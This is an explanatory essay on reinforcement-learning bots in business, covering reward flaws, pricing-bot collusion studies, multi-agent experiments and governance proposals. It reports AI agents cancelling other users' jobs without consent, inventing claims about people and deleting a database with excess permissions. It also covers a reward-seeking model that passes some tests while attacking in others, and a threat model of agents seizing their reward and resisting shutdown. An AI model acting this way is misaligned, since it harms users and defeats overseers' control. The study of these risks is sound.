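Suppose the retailer starts selling home insurance and wants the refund bot to decide claims. A customer still reports damage and sends a photograph, and the bot still chooses among the same four actions, but a typical claim is now for $12,000 of water damage.

A refund bot moved to insurance would face a wider range of actions. Nearly all valid refunds are for the price of the item, but an insurance bot has to decide how much of a damaged kitchen to pay for. The bot's $50 limit would cover almost none of the damage, so the department would ask for a much higher one.

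Feedback would also be slower. The retailer can see within weeks whether a customer has bought again, but an insurance customer may renew only once a year, and a dispute over a refused claim can take longer. Errors would be harder to reverse as well. Getting $40 for a broken mug a month late does little harm, but a later payment does not undo the harm to a family that spends the winter in a damp house.

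None of the retailer's millions of refund records involve burst pipes. The retailer could buy records of past insurance claims, but these would have the same weakness as medical records, because adjusters knew things about the houses that they never wrote down. The bot also couldn't explore by refusing a few valid claims to see what happened. The retailer might tolerate that for refunds on mugs, but refusing valid insurance claims would leave people without money it had promised them.

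The reward would fail worst. When the reward is profit minus refunds, the refund bot pays a valid $30 claim because the customer's future purchases are worth $95. An insurance customer might bring in $200 of profit a year, or about $4 a week, which is worth $76 by the same calculation, so the bot would refuse to pay a valid $12,000 claim. The version that subtracts one point per dollar paid and 50 per complaint would also refuse, because it would lose 12,000 points by paying and only 50 if the customer complained once.

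The formula never measured whether a claim was valid. In the shop, repeat business happened to make honesty profitable, so the bot treated customers well. Managers therefore had no reason to notice the flaw, and even a perfect record on refunds would not have revealed it.

Potential losses also change. If the insurance department gets 200 claims a day and the bot wrongly pays 1% of them, the department loses $24,000 a day, three times as much as on refunds. If nobody notices for 90 days, the loss is $2.16 million. That figure excludes wrongly refused claims, because customers would bear that cost.

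But with only 200 insurance claims a day, people can check all of them. At half an hour per claim, reviewing the day's $2.4 million in claims takes 100 hours, or 12 to 13 full-time reviewers. The usual objection that human approval cancels the benefit of having a bot is much weaker when the average claim is $12,000, and the bot could still save time by collecting documents and estimating repair costs.

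The bot's software for reading photographs, its logging and the technical means of enforcing a ceiling might be useful in the new department. The retailer would need a new reward, tests and grant of authority. It could then expand the bot's role as cautiously as the Chinese data centre did. Claims for food spoiled in a broken freezer would be a sensible place to start, since they are small and common, and mistakes are easy to correct.

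## What happens when many bots affect one another

A retailer could give each of its bots a sound test and a low ceiling and still lose money because of how the bots respond to one another. Premise 4 of the argument about growth is about such harms, which each bot's owner can miss.

### Two rising scores and a loss

Suppose the retailer's marketing department runs a discount bot that sends vouchers to customers who seem likely to leave. Its reward for each voucher order is what the customer pays minus what the goods cost. The refund bot's reward is what the customer spends over the next month minus the refund. The discount bot's reward leaves out refunds, which come from another department's budget, and the refund bot's reward leaves out the cost of the goods.

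The refund bot receives about 1,000 doubtful claims a day, for around $40 each. These customers used to leave whether or not it paid, so it learned to refuse them. Then the discount bot starts sending a $15 voucher to anyone who has just received a refund. The typical customer uses it on a $60 order and pays $45 for goods that cost the retailer $30. Each paid claim now has these results:

discount bot's reward = 45 − 30 = +15

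refund bot's reward = 45 − 40 = +5

retailer's profit = 45 − 30 − 40 = −25

The refund bot now scores higher for paying a doubtful claim than for refusing it, so it learns to pay such claims at its next retraining. The two bots' combined reward rises by $20,000 a day, while the retailer loses $25,000 a day.

Neither bot's owner would see this. The refund supervisor sees payments below $50 to customers who come back, and the marketing manager sees profitable orders. The finance department would notice at the end of the month that refunds were up and profit was down, but its accounts wouldn't show which bot was responsible.

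An ordinary experiment could mislead them. Suppose marketing withholds vouchers from a random half of the customers who have received refunds. The retailer loses $25 on each customer with a voucher and $40 on each one without, so each voucher appears to save $15. That is correct as long as the refund bot keeps paying doubtful claims, which it does only because of the vouchers. A better test would stop the vouchers in a few regions and train a separate copy of the refund bot there. That copy would go back to refusing doubtful claims, and the loss would disappear.

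The simplest remedy is to make one person responsible for both bots and have that person track profit per customer after refunds and the cost of goods. Engineers could also use that figure as the reward for both bots, as DoorDash's dispatch bots share a reward averaged over a region. A company has the authority to do either, so it can close this kind of gap once someone thinks to look for it.

### How pricing bots learned to keep prices high

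Nobody has that authority over the bots of two competing companies. The best-known example of what can happen is a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In it, two firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 each to make. If each firm charged whatever earned it the most that day, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

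Each firm leaves its price to a bot that uses *Q-learning*, one of the simplest kinds of RL. The bot can charge any of 15 prices, and its state consists of the two prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states. It keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the return from each price in each state, or 3,375 estimates in all. After each period it updates the one it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the next state)

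α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, γ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5.0, the period's profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the next state is 6.0. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6.0), or 5.15. The bot first chooses prices at random, then gradually shifts to the ones with the highest estimates.

The bots could not communicate, and they had no instructions to cooperate and no prior information about how the market worked. Yet they settled on prices that earned them 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. In the main experiment the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

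To find out why neither bot undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The rival typically responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to 1.54. Both bots then raised their prices again, and the episode usually ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut brought the first bot some extra sales initially but reduced its discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and failed to raise it in more than 95% of cases. Economists call this pattern of response a *reward-punishment scheme*, and many use the word *collusion* only for high prices that such a scheme supports.

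Two further tests fit that explanation. Bots that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish, priced almost competitively. Bots that cared little about future profit did too, and with γ = 0.35 the gain fell from 85% to 16%.

Each firm's owner would see a bot that chooses permitted prices and earns good profits. The harm falls on customers, who pay more because of how the two bots respond to each other.

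### A dispute about the mechanism

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of bots. They also found high prices, and prices again fell and recovered after a forced cut. But when they forced one bot to raise its price, the rival usually cut its own in much the same way. If these cuts were punishment meant to deter undercutting, there would be no obvious reason for them to follow a price increase.

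They then switched off learning and paired bots that had trained separately. The average price fell from about 1.77 to 1.53, close to the competitive level. When the bots faced an opponent programmed to cooperate until undercut and then punish forever, 77% undercut it within four periods. The researchers also calculated the best plan against each bot's partner and found that it would have earned 17.5% more on average than the bot's own plan. They conclude that prices stayed high because the bots had stopped experimenting and never found the better plan.

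Customers pay the higher price either way, but the mechanism affects which remedy would work. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, replacing one of the bots would break the pattern, at least for a while. Calvano and colleagues had already tried this with learning switched on. Profit gains fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered as the newly paired bots adjusted to each other over tens of thousands of periods.

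Under typical settings, the original bots needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern kind of RL that learns about neighbouring prices from each sale. Bots using it could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at the same rate. In 36% of the simulations, the bots' responses made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would object that a longer plan might still be profitable.

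Others doubt that the simulations describe real companies. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that there is little evidence of firms using Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which bots did not collude if they kept experimenting enough. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that the studies nearly always give every firm the same algorithm. The results also depend on how many prices the bots can choose from. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 200 prices instead of 15, the bots' prices were 23% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with 64% before.

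### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets shows that pricing software can raise prices, but not exactly how it does so. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the study's method in an article of the same name.

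No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

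Stations with falling profits might be more eager to buy the software, which would distort a simple comparison between stations that had it and those that didn't. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for support from the brand's headquarters, and estimated the effect of only the adoption that this support explained. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. A station that had been making 8 cents a litre would now make a little over 9.

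Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting the software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a lone station should have gained too. Where all had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

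This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence about RL, because suppliers reveal little about how their products work. Clark and Ershov say many such products use RL techniques, but the team could not observe which product a station had bought, or whether its neighbours had bought the same one. Frick notes that margins took a couple of years to rise, far less time than the Q-learning simulations would suggest.

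### Trading bots that become timid

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which several bots have access to an asset's true value. If they trade aggressively on that information, the price soon reveals it and their advantage disappears. They would all earn more if they traded less aggressively, but each would have an incentive to trade more than the others.

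The Q-learning bots learned to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. One arose when other investors' random trading was light and prices were slow to reflect the asset's value. If the price moved too far from the level the bots had settled on, they all began trading aggressively, which made it costly for any one bot to undercut the others.

When random trading was heavy, the bots traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive strategy produces large gains and large losses. After an unlucky loss, a bot gives the strategy a low rating and stops using it, so it gets no further results that could correct the rating. After a lucky gain, it keeps using the strategy until the luck averages out or a loss leads it to stop. Over time, the bots drop the aggressive strategies and are left with cautious ones. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

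Brown (2025) objects in the opinion article *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that there can be no collusion without an agreement or intent. That is a fair point about the word, but other investors lose money in the simulation whatever the behaviour is called, and a manager at one trading firm would see only a cautious bot making steady profits. Unlike the petrol study, the work by Dou and colleagues offers no field evidence, and they present it as a proof of concept.

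### What competition law covers

Brown's distinction matters in court because competition law generally requires an agreement between firms. Coordination without communication is therefore generally lawful, as are the high prices it produces, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). The algorithmic cases that have reached US courts have involved alleged agreements. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement.

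Cases in which competitors buy the same software are harder. Clark and Ershov describe more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, which supplied rent-setting software to American landlords. Tenants alleged that landlords had coordinated through their common supplier, an arrangement lawyers call *hub-and-spoke*. If two retailers trained their pricing bots separately, there would be no hub, and in most countries neither would break competition law merely by using its bot.

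This leaves an unusual oversight gap. The pricing manager could investigate why the bot's margins are so high, but the law gives them little reason to, and the company profits if they don't.

### Nine agents and a missing test

Pricing bots in these simulations can see only each other's prices, while language-model agents can also send messages. Two recent experiments tested whether language-model agents could settle such problems by talking. Both used general models without training them by RL on the tasks.

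*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but they couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

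The researchers measured which goal suffered when a team of agents, rather than a single agent, built the software. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the others. But in a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

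Much of the sepsis gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*. The manager had divided the work into eight modules, and often no agent ran the finished system on real data to see which patients it would send home. Agents that noticed a problem were less likely to fix it if it lay outside their own module. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole system, found harm and tried to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours explain 84% of the sepsis gap, though much less of the gap on the news task.

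The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a *safety lead*, a programmer responsible for the whole system and free to edit anyone's code. The combination raised the sepsis score by about 32 points. The lead alone raised it by 26, although the effect varied between models. A group chat helped somewhat with two models but was unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for that safety didn't reliably help either.

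The experiment covers only one company's models, and its tasks force a choice between safety and cost. Still, the safety lead resembles the remedy for the retailer's two bots, which is to make someone responsible for the combined result and give them enough authority to change the parts.

### An agent for every user

The sepsis team had shared goals, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person, as they would if every department had its own. They built 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for a limited resource, and compared separate agents with a single coordinator serving everyone. The coordinator did better in all four settings, by a margin that varied between models.

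In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. The coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

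Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value, so a manager who watched only the total would have approved of them.

In a simulated clinic, agents tried to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's separate agents succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the coordinator. In 57% of the failures, the agent acting for the patient already had every relevant fact, so missing information was often not the reason. Opus 5's agents did better overall when they couldn't message each other, because they could still read shared notes.

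The last setting involved group orders and bookings. For example, one user might ask for only a side dish, and another user's agent would place the order without it. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Agents often checked out while messages were still waiting.

Each problem needed its own solution. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, and for groups of four and eight users it could beat the coordinator. For group orders, allowing only a lead agent to check out worked no better than rerunning the task. A rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 45% for a rerun. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from about 70% to 95%,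 higher than the coordinator's.

The coordinator has an advantage in this comparison because it sees every request at once. Separate companies would rarely share a coordinator, because they would have to reveal their plans to it. That is much less of a concern within a single company, so departments that share a budget have a good reason to let one agent divide it.

### When every department runs the same model

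A company that uses one model for every department's bot has less to test and can fix all the bots with a single repair. It also risks *correlated failure*, in which many bots make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose each of the retailer's twelve bots has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one bot fails is 11%, and the chance that all twelve fail is practically zero. If all twelve run the same model and share its faults, the chance that they all fail together is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but covering for one bot takes 125 clerks and covering for twelve takes 1,500.

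Shared faults also weaken automated checks. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer missed 34 of the refund bot's 200 wrong decisions a day. If the reviewer ran on the same model as the bot and had the same blind spot for half of the 200, it would miss at least 100 a day.

Agents can fail as a group even when no single agent's log shows a mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services with limited capacity. Groups left capacity unused in all five models tested because too many members made the same choice. The researchers then gave each agent a random number, using the same number for the whole group in one version and different numbers in the other. For two models, the agents chose each service about equally often overall in both versions, but groups wasted markedly less capacity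 when their members had different numbers.

An average across all the agents would not have shown this, so an owner has to look at what the agents do at the same moment. The retailer could also add variety, for example by having its stock-ordering bots order at different times. Running the AI reviewer on a model from a different company would be worth the extra testing, although two models trained on similar data may still share faults.

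Dou and colleagues have the same concern about bots at different companies. Their simulated traders used identical algorithms, which made collusion easier but wasn't strictly necessary for it. They suggest real firms could become similar by building on the same few underlying models.

### Controls across company boundaries

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who can impose rules on the agents. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls all of them, as the retailer does with its refund and discount bots. Under *federated governance*, several organisations follow agreed rules in a shared environment, such as an online marketplace. In *open environments*, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. A company can fix less by itself in each successive setting, and Reid and colleagues find that for some risks no existing organisation is in a position to act.

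A marketplace can enforce rules of conduct on every company's agents. It could block a purchase until the agent had read its messages, as in the group-order experiment. That would prevent orders placed too early, but not false statements in messages. This weakness matters because Paliskara and colleagues found agents inventing claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs.

Shared records can help after something goes wrong. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that separate parties should set an agent's rules, carry out its work and check the result before releasing it, with tamper-resistant logs throughout. The paper presents a design but no trial, and Ruan's organisation is developing a blockchain for this purpose. Such logs could show whether the retailer's agent or the supplier's had changed an order. They would not reveal that two pricing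 bots had learned to avoid competing, because the bots would exchange no messages and the logs would contain only ordinary prices.

Regulators could test pricing bots in simulated markets before companies use them. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging bots that punish price cuts in order to keep prices high. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that what looks like punishment may be a bot's reaction to any unexpected price, and *Learning to Charge More* shows that high prices can persist without punishment. The test could therefore flag the wrong bots and miss harmful ones. It would be more informative if regulators forced prices up as well as down and paired each bot with bots it hasn't encountered before. Regulators would need copies of several companies' bots and would have to repeat the tests after retraining.

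Clark and Ershov also recommend a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. It would show whether competitors depend on the same supplier, but not whether separately trained bots have stopped competing.

Monitoring prices and margins doesn't require knowing how the bots work. It can detect the kind of harm Assad and colleagues found, but not the cause. Their German data came from a public database of fuel prices, set up to make the market more transparent. Clark and Ershov point out that such databases also let pricing software track every competitor and learn from what it does.

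A company could reduce the risk on its own by making its pricing bot keep trying lower prices, since Q-learning bots that experiment enough don't settle on high ones. But the company would probably earn less, so of all the harms that arise when bots interact, this is the one it is least likely to correct voluntarily.

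## What governance researchers propose and what the rules require

Companies have much less reason to fix a bot that makes money at other people's expense, such as a pricing bot that stops competing or a refund bot that wears customers down, than one that loses money. Researchers and governments have therefore proposed limits on which bots companies may use and requirements for overseeing them. The proposals differ partly because some address future systems that could outwit their testers, while others address ordinary agents with too many permissions.

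### Forbidding some systems

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues call for a ban on sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, which choose between plans by how well each would serve a goal over a long period. They are mainly concerned about agents trained by reinforcement learning that are too capable for anyone to test safely.

Their argument starts from the fact that training pushes an RL agent to maximize its discounted return. A very capable agent could collect high rewards indefinitely if it controlled whatever produces them and nobody could take that control away. Anyone who could correct the grader or switch off the agent would be an obstacle to that plan.

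The discount factor, γ, affects how much such a plan is worth. With γ = 0.95 per week, a reward a year from now is worth about 7% as much as the same reward today, so a year of preparation would rarely be worthwhile. With γ = 0.999, it is worth about 95% as much.

Cohen and colleagues argue that testing can't settle whether a capable agent is safe. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control is dangerous, and the agent may recognise a fake opportunity and behave well. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is dangerous, and a dangerous agent would pass the test 95% of the time. If a safe agent always passes, a pass lowers the chance that the agent is dangerous only to about 9.5%.

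Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers from building such agents and should control the resources needed to build them. Regulators would have to estimate an agent's capability from indirect signs, such as the computing power used to train it.

Experiments support part of this argument. Qi and colleagues trained a reward-seeking model that looked safe in some tests despite its attacks in others. However, the model showed no sign of trying to preserve itself, and self-preservation is a central step in the case for a ban.

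The most serious objection to the ban is that its threshold is hard to set. Two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they do, and a company can make an agent more capable after training by giving it better tools. A strict threshold would forbid many harmless systems, while a loose one could allow the agents the ban is meant to stop. The ban would also not prevent the kinds of failures that happen today. An agent was able to delete PocketOS's database without a long-term plan because it had a token with too many permissions.

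*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches, calls tools and decides whether to take another step. A fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance.

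They argue that risks to people grow as people give systems more control, and that less autonomous systems can provide many of the benefits. In one of their examples, from 1980, US warning computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

A person's control does little good, however, if the person approves whatever appears on the screen, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a dangerous command. Autonomy is also a poor predictor of how much damage an agent can do. An agent that writes its own code inside a sealed test computer can do very little harm, while the refund bot, which writes no code, can pay out $1 million a day. But the ban applies only to agents that can go beyond limits set in advance, so in practice it comes close to requiring an authority ceiling for every agent, which is much easier to defend than a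 ban on agents that write code.

### Matching oversight to autonomy

A more common proposal is to allow autonomous agents but increase oversight as their autonomy grows. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role. An *operator* directs the agent throughout, and a *collaborator* shares the work with it. A *consultant* gives advice when the agent asks, an *approver* decides only the cases the agent refers to them, and an *observer* can only watch the agent and stop it.

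Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. The refund bot has two levels, because the supervisor is an approver for claims above $50 and at most an observer for the rest.

Singapore's government published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. In it, the government asks companies to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and inform and train the people who use it. Wang (*Final Authority in AI Governance*, 2026) compares the framework with guidance from the European Union, the United States, Japan and Canada, and finds it puts very strong emphasis on the accountability of the organisation that deploys the agent.

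This approach is attractive because it directs scarce attention to the agents that act alone. The World Economic Forum also recommends oversight in proportion to autonomy. But Joshi and colleagues point out that standards mostly specify what a company should control and leave open how to enforce those controls while an agent is running.

Levels of autonomy can also mislead. A simple script that pays $10,000 to anyone who fills in a form has almost no autonomy, but it needs more oversight than an agent that drafts reports all night. A level also describes only one bot at one time. The refund bot stays at the same level when its limit rises from $50 to $200, because the supervisor is still only an observer of the payments the bot makes alone. If the retailer then adds eleven more bots, the same tired supervisor has to observe all twelve, even though each bot may have the right level of oversight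 on paper.

A framework can avoid these problems by sorting bots by possible harm as well as autonomy, and by counting each overseer's total workload. It would then require much more information than a single number from one to five.

### Making agents visible

Nobody can match oversight to an agent they don't know about. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, therefore start with information about where agents are working, what they are doing and who is responsible for them. They propose three measures:

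- *Agent identifiers* would show other people and systems that they are dealing with an agent, and which one.
- *Real-time monitoring* would flag suspicious activity as it happens.
- *Activity logs* would let investigators reconstruct it later.

Suppose the retailer's stock-ordering bot orders 90,000 mugs from a supplier that uses a bot to handle sales. With an identifier, the supplier could see which bot placed the order and whom to call. The two companies could then check their logs to see whether the order was wrong from the start or changed along the way.

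Chan and colleagues also consider agents that people run on their own computers, where a developer may be unable to see what the agents do. Businesses that supply computing power or software tools could ask those agents for identification. This would let suppliers see their customers' activities, and Chan and colleagues accept that visibility measures can threaten privacy and concentrate power.

Governments have begun to ask for similar records. Joshi and colleagues report that cybersecurity agencies in the United States and allied countries have called for a durable record of what an agent did and under whose authority. The European Union is setting up a register of high-risk AI systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, lawmakers this year kept the requirement that providers register even systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Regulators can then check whether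 a company has exempted itself too easily.

Visibility provides only the first of the four abilities that make up oversight. The refund bot's log already records every request for another photograph, but nobody counts the customers who give up. Identifiers can help trace honest companies' mistakes, but criminals will not register their agents. A marketplace could refuse any agent without an identifier, though small companies might then struggle to take part.

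Still, logs and registers make other controls possible. The retailer can't withdraw an abandoned bot's key until somebody knows the bot exists, and an investigator can't trace a harmful order through two companies without records from both.

### Who should have the final say?

Suppose a supplier provides the language model behind the refund bot and the retailer connects it to the payment system, but they disagree about whether the bot is safe enough to pay $400 claims. Wang compares two options for who should decide.

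The first gives special authority to the providers of the most capable models. They know how they trained the models and may discover dangerous abilities before any customer does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that such models should undergo technical testing and audits, and that authorities should block or reverse the release of any that fail to meet high safety standards. Anthropic's scaling policy sets capability thresholds at which the company must assess the risks and get its executives' approval.

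The second gives the final decision on an action to the organisation that authorises it and is accountable for it. The provider may know how often the model misreads a receipt, but not that the retailer has promised a particular customer a refund or that the claim is part of a lawsuit. Wang calls the danger of leaving such decisions to the provider "authority without consequence".

Wang judges each answer by who bears the consequences, who understands the context and who can see model-level dangers early. Wang also asks whether controls work across several suppliers' software, leave usable evidence and avoid concentrating power. Providers are best at seeing dangers early, but deploying organisations do better on most of the other criteria. Wang therefore favours letting providers and governments keep a dangerous model off the market, while the deploying organisation decides whether an agent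 may carry out a particular action.

Wang proposes a scheme called *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, which keeps a record of each consequential action. For a $400 refund, a retailer's system would check whether the bot may propose the payment, open a record, note the assumptions behind the proposal, obtain a supervisor's approval and record the result. The retailer could keep the same form of record when it changed suppliers. Wang supports the scheme with a comparison of governance documents, but offers no trial showing that it prevents harm.

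Wang's argument is weak because it assumes that the deploying organisation bears the consequences. If a refund bot refuses valid claims, the customers lose money and the retailer may gain. If two pricing bots keep prices high, both companies profit. Giving deployers the final say makes sense for mistakes that cost them money, but other people need protection that does not depend on deployers' goodwill.

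If one model has the same fault at 500 companies, each company may see only one odd incident, while the provider can see the pattern. The provider can also invalidate a company's recent tests by changing the model. A sensible division of responsibility would require the provider to report faults and give notice of changes. Either side could stop the bot, but both would have to agree to restart it.

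Many RL bots are run by the company that developed them. DoorDash, for example, developed and runs its own dispatch controller, so no outside provider can veto a release, and someone else inside the company must have that power.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act is the most detailed binding law on these questions, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law called the AI Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Some other parts of the Act already apply under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

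Whether a bot is high-risk depends on its use, not its training method. The high-risk systems listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. A dispatch bot that gave the best orders to couriers who rarely refused work would probably be high-risk. DoorDash's controller, which adjusts a weight for each store using waiting times and courier supply, looks much more like an exempt system. The retailer's refund bot would probably be exempt too.

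If the retailer's personnel department adapts the refund agent to rank job applicants, the agent becomes high-risk under the Act, and the retailer takes on the duties of its provider. According to the law firm William Fry, draft guidelines from the European Commission would also treat an entire system as high-risk if its broad purpose includes a high-risk use. A supplier that advertises one agent for refunds, scheduling and hiring would then have to meet the stricter rules for the whole agent.

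Article 14 of the Act concerns how providers design high-risk systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires abilities similar to the four that make up oversight. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

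Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification: two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25%, which is an improvement but still misses most errors.

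Kaptein and colleagues note that a person who approves one proposed action may not know whether the steps leading to it already broke a rule.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The companies must also monitor the system, tell affected workers about it before using it at the workplace, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

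Many companies point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, argues that they need to show who the named reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and how a case moves up the organisation. Companies also need a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A regulator could use that record to check whether anyone had ever stopped the bot.

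Logging decisions is much easier than judging them. Six months of the refund bot's decisions would produce about 3.65 million log entries. If the retailer released a new version of the bot every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, those entries would cover about 876 versions.

The Act partly addresses retraining. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not require a new assessment. The FDA accepts similar change plans for medical devices. The rule gives providers a reason to set limits early, but its value depends on whether the original assessment covered how the system might learn to earn rewards without doing the task as intended.

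Breaking the duties in Article 14 or 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. This gives companies a much stronger reason to comply than a voluntary framework does. But the Act assesses systems mainly one at a time, so two low-risk bots that do harm together could both fall outside its main duties. Ordinary consumer law still applies, and a shop must pay a refund it owes regardless of which bot refused the claim.

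### What US supervisors tell banks

In April 2026, the three main US federal bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on computer models, which long predated language-model agents. The new version, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

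Several of its recommendations suit narrow RL bots. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, compare its results with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. If a bank extends a model to a new use, it should consider further analysis and check whether its existing controls still fit. A bank that moved a bot from credit cards to car loans would therefore have a reason to reopen the approval.

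The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, which is criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment had similar powers over the other agents' code. Under the guidance, banks should assess their models together as well as separately, since several may depend on the same data or assumptions. Few other rules address harms between bots so directly.

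A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". A language-model agent that negotiates repayments is therefore excluded, but the guidance covers other AI models, probably including a controller that picks one of five credit limits. It's unclear which RL systems are excluded because the guidance doesn't define "agentic", and even a small controller may take actions without asking anyone. The supervisors said in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

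An article in American Banker criticized the change for leaving bankers to sort out the risks of agents by themselves. But the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting from October, describes US supervisors still asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down.

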